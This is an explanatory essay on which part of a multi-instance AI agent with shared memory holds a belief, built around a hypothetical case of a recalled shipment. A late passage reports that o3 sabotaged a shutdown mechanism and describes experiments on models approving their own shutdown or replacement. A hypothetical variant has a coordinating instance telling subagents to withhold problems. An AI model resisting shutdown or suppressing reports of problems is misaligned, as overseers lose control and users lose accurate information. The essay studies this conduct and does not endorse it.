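# Attributing beliefs and goals to AI systems that rely on other model instances or shared memory

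## How these systems are built, and what it means to say that one believes something

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a search, editing a file or sending a message, to carry out a task that a person has set. Most early agents were one model working through one conversation. Many current agents run several copies of a model at the same time, which split the task between them and read from shared notes that may outlast every copy that wrote them. People still describe these systems the way they describe one another, saying that the agent knew about a fault or thought a file was safe to delete. We don't have to ask which part of a person knew something, but we do have to ask this about an agent made up of a dozen running copies and a shared notes file, and the answer can affect important conclusions, including whether the agent lied.

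Answering takes some knowledge of the machinery, and also some view of what a belief is.

### The parts

A *model* is a trained neural network. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The surrounding software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the model again. The weights do not change in ordinary use, so many copies of one model can run at once. Each running use of the model, with its own text, is an *instance*.

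An instance's *context* is the text it has available when it produces its next output: the user's request, the developer's instructions, earlier messages, and search results. Apart from randomness in how tokens are chosen, two instances of the same model differ only in their contexts. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a standard model begins each new conversation in the same state and carries nothing over from the last one in its weights. It can learn from its context, but that learning disappears with the context.

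A conversation can go on for weeks while the hardware behind it changes from one message to the next. A *thread* is a series of exchanges connected by one continuing record, whichever machine or copy of the model processes each step. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing a user talks to is bound to a thread of this kind.

Contexts have limited room, so developers also keep information in *stores*. A store is any record outside the weights and the context that an instance can read, such as a notes file or a search index. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the recent history of agents as a shift in where developers look for capability, first in the weights, then in the context, and now increasingly in the software around the model. They give the example of a coding agent that has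 to add a feature to a large body of code. Without a store, the project's layout, its conventions and the state of the work must all fit into the prompt. A store lets the instance look them up when it needs them. The network may be exactly the same in both cases, so an assessor who examined only the network would miss most of the difference.

A store that several instances read and write is *shared memory*. Often one instance, the *coordinating instance*, divides a task among others, the *subagents*. The *arrangement* is the whole set of instances and stores that work on the task together. One subagent has access to what another has read only if the software passes it on, even when both are copies of the same model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal description of agents in which each agent has its own visible portion of the history. Whether that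 portion includes other agents' messages depends on how the system is designed.

### How a fact travels from one instance to another

Suppose a wholesaler uses such an arrangement to check its stock, and a subagent reads on a supplier's page that the maker has recalled lot 7. At this point the fact is only in the subagent's context. If the subagent finishes its job and the software discards that context, the arrangement no longer contains the fact.

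Suppose instead that the subagent writes a note. Hu and colleagues call this step formation, and they stress that the agent selects what looks useful for later and leaves out most of the transcript. If the subagent writes "supplier page checked, some notices" instead of "lot 7 recalled", the recall is lost before the note is filed. The software then files the note, which Hu and colleagues call evolution. It may merge the note with similar ones, resolve a conflict between two entries or delete entries that seem to have little value, and it usually builds an index so that a later search can find the note by its words or meaning.

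The note reaches a second instance only if that instance, or software acting for it, sends a query that retrieves this note from the many in the store. A query about the customer's delivery address probably won't retrieve it. If the search returns the note, the software places the note's text in the second instance's context.

Even there, the note is only text among other text. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that each token becomes a long list of numbers inside the model, and that in each layer a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the numbers at the last position alone, so the instance writes what it would have written without the note unless information from the note reaches that position.

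Hu and colleagues' notation makes the dependence exact. Leaving out their indices for time and agent, let M be the contents of the store, o what the agent observes, Q the task, and m the material that retrieval brings back. Then

m = R(M, o, Q) and a = π(o, m, Q),

where R is the retrieval procedure, a is the action and π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it turns inputs into actions. M does not occur in the second formula. The store bears on the action only through m. Delete the recall note from the store, and if retrieval returns the same items as before, the instance will act as before. A direct message from the subagent would be a different route, since it would form part of o.

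When a system reads the store also matters. Some of the systems that Hu and colleagues describe consult it only once, at the start of a task. If a subagent writes a note halfway through, the note cannot reach the coordinating instance through the store during that task. We can truthfully say "the system had the information" as soon as the note is stored, but this does not help explain what the coordinating instance wrote before the note reached it.

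### Belief and goal

We ordinarily think of a belief as something that guides action in light of a goal. I take an umbrella because I think it will rain and I want to stay dry. If I didn't care about staying dry, expecting rain wouldn't lead me to take it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote a careful version of this idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treats both beliefs and desires as dispositions to act. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would probably bring it about if your beliefs were correct. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would probably get you what you want if that belief and all your others were correct.

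Belief and goal are each defined in terms of the other, so a single piece of behaviour can't establish either one. An instance that tells a user to sell some goods might believe that they are sound and aim to give a correct answer. It might also believe that the maker has recalled them and aim to get the sale through. To tell these apart, an assessor needs to see more behaviour, such as how the instance answers a direct question about recalls, or whether it changes its answer when shown the recall notice.

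The definitions don't settle what it takes for a system to have such a disposition. Philosophers give two main answers, and the assessor would look at different evidence under each.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has a belief or goal when ascribing it explains and predicts the system's behaviour well. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave an early statement of this view for machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He wrote that an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict its behaviour or repair it. Such ascriptions remain useful even when we have the complete program, because we usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment and a full simulation may be far too slow.

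McCarthy's example is a thermostat, which on his account has three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or all right) and one goal, that the room should be all right. It has no beliefs about other subjects, such as the weather. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, but the case shows how little the ascription requires. Several criteria limit what we can ascribe. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with new information, and explain the machine's actions as reasonable steps towards its goals. The machine's assertions should count among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. Fewer beliefs are better than more, so we ascribe none to stones. Where several schemes of ascription do about equally well, the machine believes only what all of them agree on.

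The best-known version of this view is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means predicting it by asking what a rational agent with its beliefs and goals would do, and for Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an agent. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs are still more than an observer's interpretation. On this account, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more compact than a list of every item, and talk of beliefs picks out patterns in behaviour that are real in this sense, even where it gets details wrong. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List favours a stronger realism, in which a good explanation in terms of beliefs is evidence that something is an agent but isn't what makes it one, just as a driving licence indicates that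 someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three standards for explaining behavior by beliefs and desires. The explanation's predictions should be right often enough (accuracy), cover many independently describable situations (power), and be easy to derive (tractability). Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to fall fails on power, because we can't specify when the apple wants to fall except by watching it. Explaining a friend's behavior by a desire for coffee does well on all three, and its predictions are much easier to derive than those of atomic physics. On this account, no particular internal state has to correspond to the belief.

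### Belief as a state inside the system

The representational standard is stricter, since it requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and guides behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein developed a version of it for language models, partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs from people don't work on models. A researcher can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they pick happens, but a model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. Researchers with access to the network can, however, read and alter any number in it, which nobody can do with a human brain, so Herrmann and Levinstein advise looking for beliefs there.

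Researchers often look for beliefs in a model with a *probe*, a small separate program they use to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true, based on some of the model's internal numbers and not the text that produced them. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling what a probe finds belief-like, and an internal state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the state gets things mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief. In earlier work the same two authors re-examined probes that another team had trained to high accuracy on simple facts, and found that the training sentences contained no negations. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common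 facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probes had been detecting something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences.

*Coherence* means that a statement and its negation should not both be read as true, and that rewording a sentence should not change the reading. A researcher can test for this without knowing the facts, for example by checking that the number of stars in the Milky Way is not read as both even and odd. But other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are about as coherent as truth.

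*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. The evidence for it is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal direction separating true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this requirement as partly a matter of our convenience, and expect better methods to change what satisfies it.

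*Use* means that the model relies on the state when it produces output, and of the four this one matters most for systems with stores. Researchers can test for it by altering the state and checking whether the output changes. In a hypothetical example, they shift the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and ask the model what to carry in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the state was functioning as a belief. Marks and Tegmark ran tests of this kind, altering the supposed truth-encoding state and measuring how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" shifted. No full test yet covers everything a model does.

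One of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside language models has weakened since 2024. They wrote that the models do no long-term planning and offer little behaviour from which to infer beliefs. But Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe coding agents that break a goal into parts, write and test code across many files and change course when a plan fails, which gives an interpretationist plenty of behaviour to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein's other reason, access to the internals, applies only to people who have the weights.

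### Where each standard looks when there are several parts

The two standards diverge further when the system has several parts, because applying either one requires choosing a *unit of attribution*, the thing said to have the belief or goal. An interpretationist can treat a subagent, the coordinating instance or the whole arrangement as the unit, and test in each case whether attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts its output. More than one unit may pass this test.

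McCarthy had a small version of this problem with the heating at home, which had one thermostat upstairs, one downstairs and a third on the furnace for the hot water. When it was too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve. Ascribing beliefs was still useful because each belief belonged to a particular part, which helped the owner work out where to look. McCarthy declined to say that the system as a whole knew it could not shut off the water, since it had no way to report the failure or allow for it.

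Another of McCarthy's cases, a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, fits a subagent whose report never arrives. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because a repairer needs to know that. It doesn't follow that the furnace knows. McCarthy tentatively described the information in books as "a passive form of knowledge", and an unread note in a memory store might count as that at most.

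Someone who holds the representational standard asks where the state is and what uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their requirements for a single network, so the candidates are patterns of activity inside one instance, and a line in a notes file can at most cause such a pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein separate lasting representations, which lie in the weights, from active ones, which arise as the network processes a prompt. A store lasts as the weights do, but an instance has to fetch from it. A more generous view, in the spirit of Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument that a notebook can be part of a person's memory, would count the note as a state of the arrangement. The note would still have to meet the requirement of use, which one can test by changing only the note and seeing whether the behaviour changes. By the formulas above, it can change only if retrieval returns something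 different.

An interpretationist can in principle accept that a whole system believes something that none of its parts believes, if attributing that belief is the best way to predict the system's behavior. The representational standard makes this harder to show, because someone has to identify the state that represents the belief. Neither standard lets an assessor conclude that an agent believed something merely because it was in the notes.

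### Those who deny that language models believe anything

All this assumes that belief is the right kind of thing to look for, and some researchers think it isn't. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" lead people to see these systems as more human than they are. Shanahan argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewarded a system for doing with how the system does it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and they did so partly by tracking the truth, at least in some domains.

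A second way to deny that language models have beliefs is to compare them to libraries and printing presses. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls them a cultural technology, which passes on what people have written. The comparison is more appealing for a system with a search index, which contains a sort of library. Lederman and Mahowald defend this view at some length, then raise a difficulty for it. A model can draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, invent names for its parts and use those names to describe it. No human text used those names for those parts, so it is hard to see where the model could have copied their reference from. The explanation is easy if the model has beliefs and intentions, though Lederman and Mahowald stop short of claiming that it does.

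Goldstein and Levinstein, who are fairly friendly to the idea of machine belief, list complaints that are harder to dismiss.

An agent's goals come from the user's prompt. Each session starts blank, so the agent doesn't build up settled beliefs. Small changes in wording can greatly change its behaviour, and this instability seems to them the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to it. They see two possible replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind the varying answers. They leave the question open. The objection that each session starts blank is weaker if the agent has memory that lasts between sessions, provided that memory counts as the agent's own.

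Chalmers offers a way to proceed without settling the dispute. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour is interpretable, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes p. Quasi-desires are defined the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself in these terms, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and makes no claim about what belief is. Someone who thinks that language models believe nothing can still agree that an instance quasi-believes the shipment is safe, and use this to predict what it will write next.

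In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, the software engineer Ben Congdon (2025) objects that the term applies too easily. Even ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that turned its users' statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Lederman and Mahowald's standard offers a reply. If a suitable scheme has to predict behaviour better than its rivals, ELIZA doesn't qualify, because describing it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes. Congdon also holds that philosophers must eventually say whether a quasi-belief is a belief. That is surely right for some purposes, since whether anyone can harm an AI system may depend on whether it has real desires. But the question of where in an arrangement a belief is located arises with or without the prefix "quasi-". Someone who denies that quasi-beliefs are beliefs still has to say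 whether a quasi-belief belongs to a subagent, to the coordinating instance or to the whole arrangement.

### The shipment case

Suppose a user at the wholesaler asks whether the firm may sell a certain shipment. The coordinating instance gives each of two subagents part of the job. Subagent A reads in the recall notices that the maker has recalled lot 7. Subagent B reads in the delivery papers that the shipment comes from lot 7. The coordinating instance then tells the user that the firm may sell the shipment.

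The answer is wrong, even though the system had the information needed to get it right. Subagent A has information about the recall but not about which lot the shipment belongs to, while subagent B has information about the lot but not the recall. Neither piece of information is alarming alone, but together they show that the firm must not sell the shipment. The user receives the same answer in each of the following four variants, which differ in how the system produces it.

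In variant 1, neither subagent reported what it had read. Each fact stayed in one subagent's context, and no context or store ever contained both.

In variant 2, both subagents wrote their facts to shared memory, but the coordinating instance never retrieved the notes, perhaps because it checked the shared memory only at the start. An auditor who looked there afterwards would find the two notes together and be tempted to conclude that the agent knew.

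In variant 3, the coordinating instance retrieved both notes, so the facts were in its context when it answered, but it disregarded them. This could have happened in at least two ways. The notes may have had almost no effect on the computation that produced the answer, or the instance may have represented the shipment as recalled and approved the sale anyway. The transcript may look the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require further questions or an intervention on the model's internal states.

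In variant 4, the coordinating instance had told the subagents at the start not to report problems, and they complied. Its context lacks the same two facts as in variant 1, so it is just as ignorant about lot 7. But its instruction to the subagents also needs explaining. It may be evidence of a goal of getting the sale approved, or of something more ordinary, such as a clumsy attempt to keep the reports short.

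## Deciding which thing has the belief

Once the wholesaler in the shipment case learns about lot 7, someone will ask whether the agent knew. The answer depends on what "the agent" means, and it could mean at least six things: the model, the hardware that ran it, any one of the three instances, the thread of exchanges with the user, the helpful assistant the user seemed to be talking to, or the whole arrangement.

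Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem. Part of the problem is whether a model taking part in thousands of conversations at once amounts to one mind or thousands. The other part concerns identity over time, and whether the thing that answered the first message in a conversation also answers the twentieth.

Chalmers proposes five criteria for identifying the thing we talk to. It should process our messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and be a single unified system. The beliefs and desires we attribute to it in theory should also match the ones it appears to have. These criteria suit a chatbot with one user, but they are harder to satisfy all at once when a dozen instances are working together.

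### The model and the hardware

People usually attribute beliefs to the model, for example by saying that Claude thinks something or GPT knows it. This is sometimes correct, as when every copy of a model gives the same wrong date for a battle or approves sales whenever the paperwork is incomplete. The cause is then probably in the weights, and the remedy is to retrain the model.

The model is a much less plausible holder of beliefs that an agent picks up during a task. Chalmers gives three reasons for rejecting it as the believer. A model is an abstract function that need not be running. It doesn't change during a conversation, though whatever we are talking to seems to learn things. And its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit any one coherent set of beliefs. We can answer the first objection by considering only running copies of the model, but the other two remain. In the shipment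 case, all three instances may be copies of one model. If that model were the believer, it would both have seen and not have seen the recall notice.

A particular machine is at least a concrete thing that changes over time, but there may be no single machine that handles a whole conversation. Operators split one conversation between several processors and send successive messages to different servers. Each machine also serves many conversations at once, and could be generating advice to sell for one user and advice to hold the goods back for another. The hardware explains slow replies and crashes, but it's hard to see what it would explain about lot 7.

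### The instance and the thread

Philosophers often call an instance a virtual instance because it can move between machines. Chalmers compares it to an online shopping cart, an analogy retold in the forum essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* The cart's data may be spread across many servers, but a customer who puts a book in the cart will find it there later, and people still regard the cart as real.

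An instance has one context, which determines what it has and hasn't read. Beckmann and Butlin add an argument from how the network operates. As a model processes a token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for it: a key, which indicates what kind of information is available at that position, and a value, which contains the information. The software stores both, and the model uses them when it processes later tokens. An instance therefore carries forward much more than the words of the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, they count 64,000 channels feeding into the prediction at token 101 (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, across 100 earlier positions), and each channel carries 128 numbers.

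Some of what a model carries forward as it writes looks like an intention. Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude had written the first word of that line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

Identifying the believer with a single instance is a problem when the software switches models partway through a conversation, say from a fast model to one that reasons at length. The switch starts a new instance, though the user may notice nothing. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, in which each instance receives the previous one's conversation history as context, a link he calls roughly a memory relation. If we treat the thing we talk to as a virtual entity bound to the thread, we can explain why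 a user can write "as you told me yesterday" and get a sensible reply, even if a different model produced yesterday's message.

Congdon argues that the same reasoning goes further than Chalmers wants. A developer could switch between two models at every token, and Congdon expects, without having tried it, that the text would still be coherent. Coherent text would then be poor evidence that one continuing thing wrote it. Congdon suggests that threads exist only at the level of single tokens, if they exist at all. The rhyme example is a reason to doubt this when one model does all the writing, because a state formed at one token guided several later ones. If two models alternated, each would have to work out its own plan from the text so far.

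Beckmann and Butlin think this already happens in an ordinary model switch. The new model can't use the old one's keys and values, so it processes the transcript from the beginning and computes its own. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new model might settle on a different rhyme and write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." They conclude that such a conversation contains several minds in succession, one for each model. An interpretationist has less reason to agree, because if both models go on as though the shipment is sound, one set of beliefs predicts what both write. The choice between instance and thread depends partly on which standard of belief the assessor uses, though the choice makes little difference in the shipment case, where the model doesn't change.

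### One doctor taking over another's notes

In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that chatbots create a "persisting interlocutor illusion", because nothing persists through a conversation in the way users imagine. Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event. A data centre in Vancouver might handle one message, another in Virginia the next, and a third in Texas the one after that, with only a text record connecting them.

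Birch compares this to medical care in the UK, where patients used to see one family doctor and now see a different one each time. Patients would not accept a doctor's claim that this no longer matters because each successor will get a full transcript of every appointment and will therefore count as the same doctor. Birch also argues that if the next copy of a model reconstructed beliefs and desires from the transcript, they would probably differ a good deal from the originals, because the model's internal state at one step does little to determine its state at the next.

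The analogy is flawed because two doctors have different brains. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out that a doctor's state of mind depends on more than the notes, such as whether they have had a coffee, while a language model sees only the text. For a fair comparison, the second doctor would need the first one's brain and entire history of experience, and then it is not obvious that the patient has lost anyone. The essay also accuses Birch of assuming that a person survives only if the same physical processes do. That is a little unfair, since Birch also considers psychological accounts of survival and argues that chatbots do not meet their criteria.

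The mechanics count against Birch's view when the same model continues the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin explain that the new server normally recomputes the keys and values from the transcript and gets the same numbers as the old server, apart from small rounding differences. Randomness affects which token the software picks, but once that token is in the transcript, any copy of the model that reads it will compute much the same states. They leave open whether this is one instance that the servers keep rebuilding or a series of instances that each repeat their predecessor's history, but the answer makes no difference to predicting what the system will write.

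Birch's objection is stronger when a different model takes over. Birch is mainly concerned with whether users are right to think that a conscious friend or partner is there. They could be wrong about this even if belief-like states carry over from one server to the next.

### The character

Keeling and Street (2026) answer Birch differently in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They say that Birch looks for the interlocutor in the wrong place. In their view, we talk to a character, such as the helpful assistant, whose mind is in the conversation rather than inside any network. It emerges as the user and the LLM each predict what the other will do and adjust to it.

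They use the example of a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza, a servile bard. To predict how the Queen will react when the bard speaks out of turn, it helps to know that she wants order at court. Nobody could predict the Queen's reaction from the activity of Roberta's neurons. By interpretationist standards, then, the Queen seems to have beliefs and desires.

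Keeling and Street nevertheless deny that the Queen has any beliefs, because we can explain the game equally well with two minds instead of four. Roberta and Callum want to keep the game going and know how their characters are supposed to behave. This explanation also covers more, since it still works when Callum breaks off to complain that Roberta has played the Queen out of character.

Keeling and Street reject the view that the assistant is like the Queen and the LLM like Roberta, because they think the LLM has no coherent psychology of its own that could explain the assistant's. They also deny that the assistant is like Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people guessing separately at Wilson's opinions would have no way to check their guesses, whereas two users who disagree about whether the assistant will refuse a request can find out by making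 it. That leaves the character itself as the thing with beliefs, regardless of which models, or which copies of them, produce its words.

All of this assumes interpretationism, which Keeling and Street say they don't defend. If it is false, the assistant could be the most useful thing to attribute beliefs to and still have none. The idea that its beliefs exist in the conversation also loses its support, because a transcript does nothing until a network reads it. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal states can still accept one part of their reply, the argument (also made in the forum essay) that a second doctor who duplicated the first one's memories and dispositions would be psychologically continuous with the first. But this only covers cases where the same model, or one very like it, continues. Keeling and Street need interpretationism to support their further claim that a character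 survives a change to a merely similar model.

However, characters may have some basis inside the network. Researchers have found persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to personality traits. In work that Beckmann and Butlin review, Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between the roles. Lampinen and colleagues found that the internal direction separating true claims from false ones depends on which persona the model has adopted, a result that bears more directly on belief. If that holds generally, a probe of the kind described earlier detects what the current character treats as true. Someone who holds the representational standard would then have a reason to attribute the belief to a character within an instance. Beckmann and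 Butlin propose two new candidates, this one and a persona of the model as a whole.

Attributing beliefs to the character helps explain why they can change suddenly. Congdon notes that a single prompt telling a model to play a villain can reverse its apparent beliefs at once, even though the thread continues. The character is less useful in the shipment case because all three instances presumably play the same conscientious assistant, so we can't tell from the character which of them had read the recall notice.

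### The arrangement, and a rule for counting agents

Engineers usually use "agent" to mean something larger than the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of the work. Treating an arrangement of several such systems as the agent explains how it finishes a job too large for any single context, and why the work can continue after a subagent crashes. The difficulty with attributing beliefs to an arrangement is that the information in it may never be combined, as in variant 1, where the recall and the lot number stayed in separate contexts.

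In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest a rule for deciding when several parts make up one agent. They want the law to be able to penalise the AI that did the harm, so they need a way to tell one AI from another. Their rule is to look for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Mental states belong to the same agent if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way that produces action.

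Arbel and colleagues trace this to John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, though the wording is modern. Locke was concerned with consciousness, and later philosophers usually present his view as a claim about memory, that I am the person whose thoughts and experiences I remember. Arbel and colleagues leave consciousness out and ask only whether something behaves as if it were rationally pursuing goals.

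In variant 1, the two subagents' information belongs in different bundles under the rule, because nothing A learned could combine with anything B learned. This is true even though A and B are copies of one model. If both had reported to the coordinating instance and it had used their reports, there would be a case for a single bundle.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the rule with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two agents. If both are content so long as either one gets what she wants, the law must treat them as one. This makes sense for deterrence, but two copies of a model that never communicate may have exactly the same goal while neither can act on what the other has read. An assessor who wants to know what an agent believed should therefore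 look for beliefs that interact, not just shared goals.

The rule is hard to apply for six reasons. In one example, an agent starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, which makes it difficult to see where one bundle ends and the next begins. Systems from different companies can also work together so closely that knowing which product is which doesn't show where one agent ends and another begins. An agent can change piece by piece as its developer updates the weights, rewrites its instructions and replaces its context, until nothing of the original is left. Some instances exist for a few minutes and others work on a project for years, so general rules are hard to write. Copying can make it unclear which copy is the original, and it comes in degrees, since someone may copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the entire conversation so far.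 Finally, nobody can simply read an agent's beliefs off its weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Some of these problems matter more than others for questions about belief. We can ask what the coordinating instance believed when it answered the user without deciding whether it would survive an update next month. Swarms and the difficulty of reading beliefs are more serious because they can make it harder to tell which states interact. Message logs help by recording which messages each instance received, more completely than any record we have for human groups, but they don't show whether the instance used those messages.

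### What language models treat as "I"

One could also ask the systems themselves. Hao and Ho (2026) tried something similar with five open-weight models in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They told each model that another deployment existed with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was itself. The models answered yes less than 1% of the time.

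They then trained separate versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, it meant the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes and made no value judgements. Afterwards, the versions trained to identify with their weights said the identical deployment was themselves in 70% of answers. The figure was 80% for those trained to identify with their goal, 83% for preferences, 39% for the model family and 0% for the running instance.

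The training also affected what the models chose in hypothetical scenarios. Hao and Ho asked them to approve a plan to shut down the current deployment, delete its parameters and hand the work to a replacement. The versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time if the replacement was identical and 18% if it was an unrelated system. For the versions that identified with the running instance, the rates were 11% and 5%. Before the training, the models were slightly more willing to approve an unrelated replacement (58%) than an identical one (47%).

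An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the dangers of AI systems, tested whether models would resist being shut down, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held "the only copy of you" and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies. They may be right, but the added words also made the shutdown sound final. Separating the two effects would require a prompt in which the current run ends for good while other copies continue.

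A prompt can easily influence a model's idea of itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, observed that models lacked a stable sense of which model they were, and found that telling a model its true name strongly affected how much it favoured itself over rivals.

We can't infer from any of this which unit has the beliefs. Training on about a thousand dialogues changed the models' answers about what they are, but not which instances could read which text. A subagent that calls the coordinating instance "me" still has no access to that instance's context. The answers do matter for predicting behaviour, though Hao and Ho measured choices between options in imagined situations, not the models' actions.

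### Choosing the unit for a given question

No candidate is best for every purpose, so the assessor has to choose one for the question at hand. A workable procedure is to name the behaviour that needs explaining, list the units that might have the relevant beliefs, and choose the smallest one that predicts the behaviour as well as any larger unit would. A small unit is preferable because a larger one may include information that had nothing to do with the behaviour, such as the unread notes in variant 2.

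To check whether a unit is large enough, the assessor can imagine changing something outside it while keeping everything inside the same. If the behaviour would change, the unit is too small. For a single reply, one instance is nearly always large enough, since its weights and context determine what it is likely to write next. A smaller unit would not be enough, because the reply takes many tokens to write and, as with the rhyme, a plan formed early can govern what comes later. The assessor needs a larger unit when the behaviour includes what several instances do, or when the question is how the system would have responded if the world had been different.

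The coordinating instance is the smallest unit that predicts the reply telling the user that the firm may sell the shipment. In variants 1, 2 and 4, neither fact was in the instance's context, so we have no grounds for saying that it believed the shipment was subject to a recall. In variant 3, both facts were in its context, so it might have believed this, and the assessor has to investigate further.

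Suppose the wholesaler asks whether another branch would get the same answer. If other copies of the model also disregard the two notes when they have them in context, the explanation lies in the model. If the user returns the next day and asks why "you" approved the sale, the right unit is the thread, since the software may have passed the conversation to another machine or another model overnight. If the wholesaler wants to know how often the system will let recalled goods through, the unit is the whole arrangement of instances, because the result depends on what the subagents read, what they report and when the coordinating instance checks the notes. The arrangement is then the right place to look for the fault, but it doesn't follow that the arrangement believed anything about lot 7, since a system can carry and lose information without believing it.

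In variant 4, we can explain subagent A's silence by looking only at A, which followed an instruction not to report problems. To explain why both subagents kept quiet, we need to look at the coordinating instance, which gave them both the instruction. A's silence is therefore weak evidence of what A wanted, and to find out whether anything in the system was trying to get the sale approved, we have to start with the coordinating instance.

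## Deciding whether a memory store is part of the agent

An assessor who has chosen a thread or an arrangement as the unit still has to decide where it ends. A notes file might be part of the agent, as a person's memory is part of the person, or it might be something the agent uses, like a telephone directory. The difference matters most in variant 2 of the shipment case, where both facts about lot 7 were in shared memory but the coordinating instance never retrieved them. If the shared memory is part of the agent, the agent in a sense believed both facts all along.

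### Inga, Otto and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, gave the best-known argument for counting a store as part of a mind. In one of their examples, people play Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player takes about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape in imagination, but only about 300 to turn it on the screen by pressing a button, including the time to choose the button. Players often press it just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers compare this with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that we would happily call the implant's work thinking, so we should say the same of the button's, because the main difference is where the work happens. Their parity principle generalises this argument to say that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if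 it went on inside, then it is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, as well as cognitive processes, can extend outside the head. They compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down what he learns. Both then walk there. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. This is a *standing* belief, whereas an *occurrent* belief is one that is active in her mind at the time. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also had the standing belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what Inga's memory does for her.

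Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, because it adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does. It would be like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto, physically identical from the skin inwards, whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street. Only the notebooks differ, so if the two men have different beliefs, the difference lies outside their heads.

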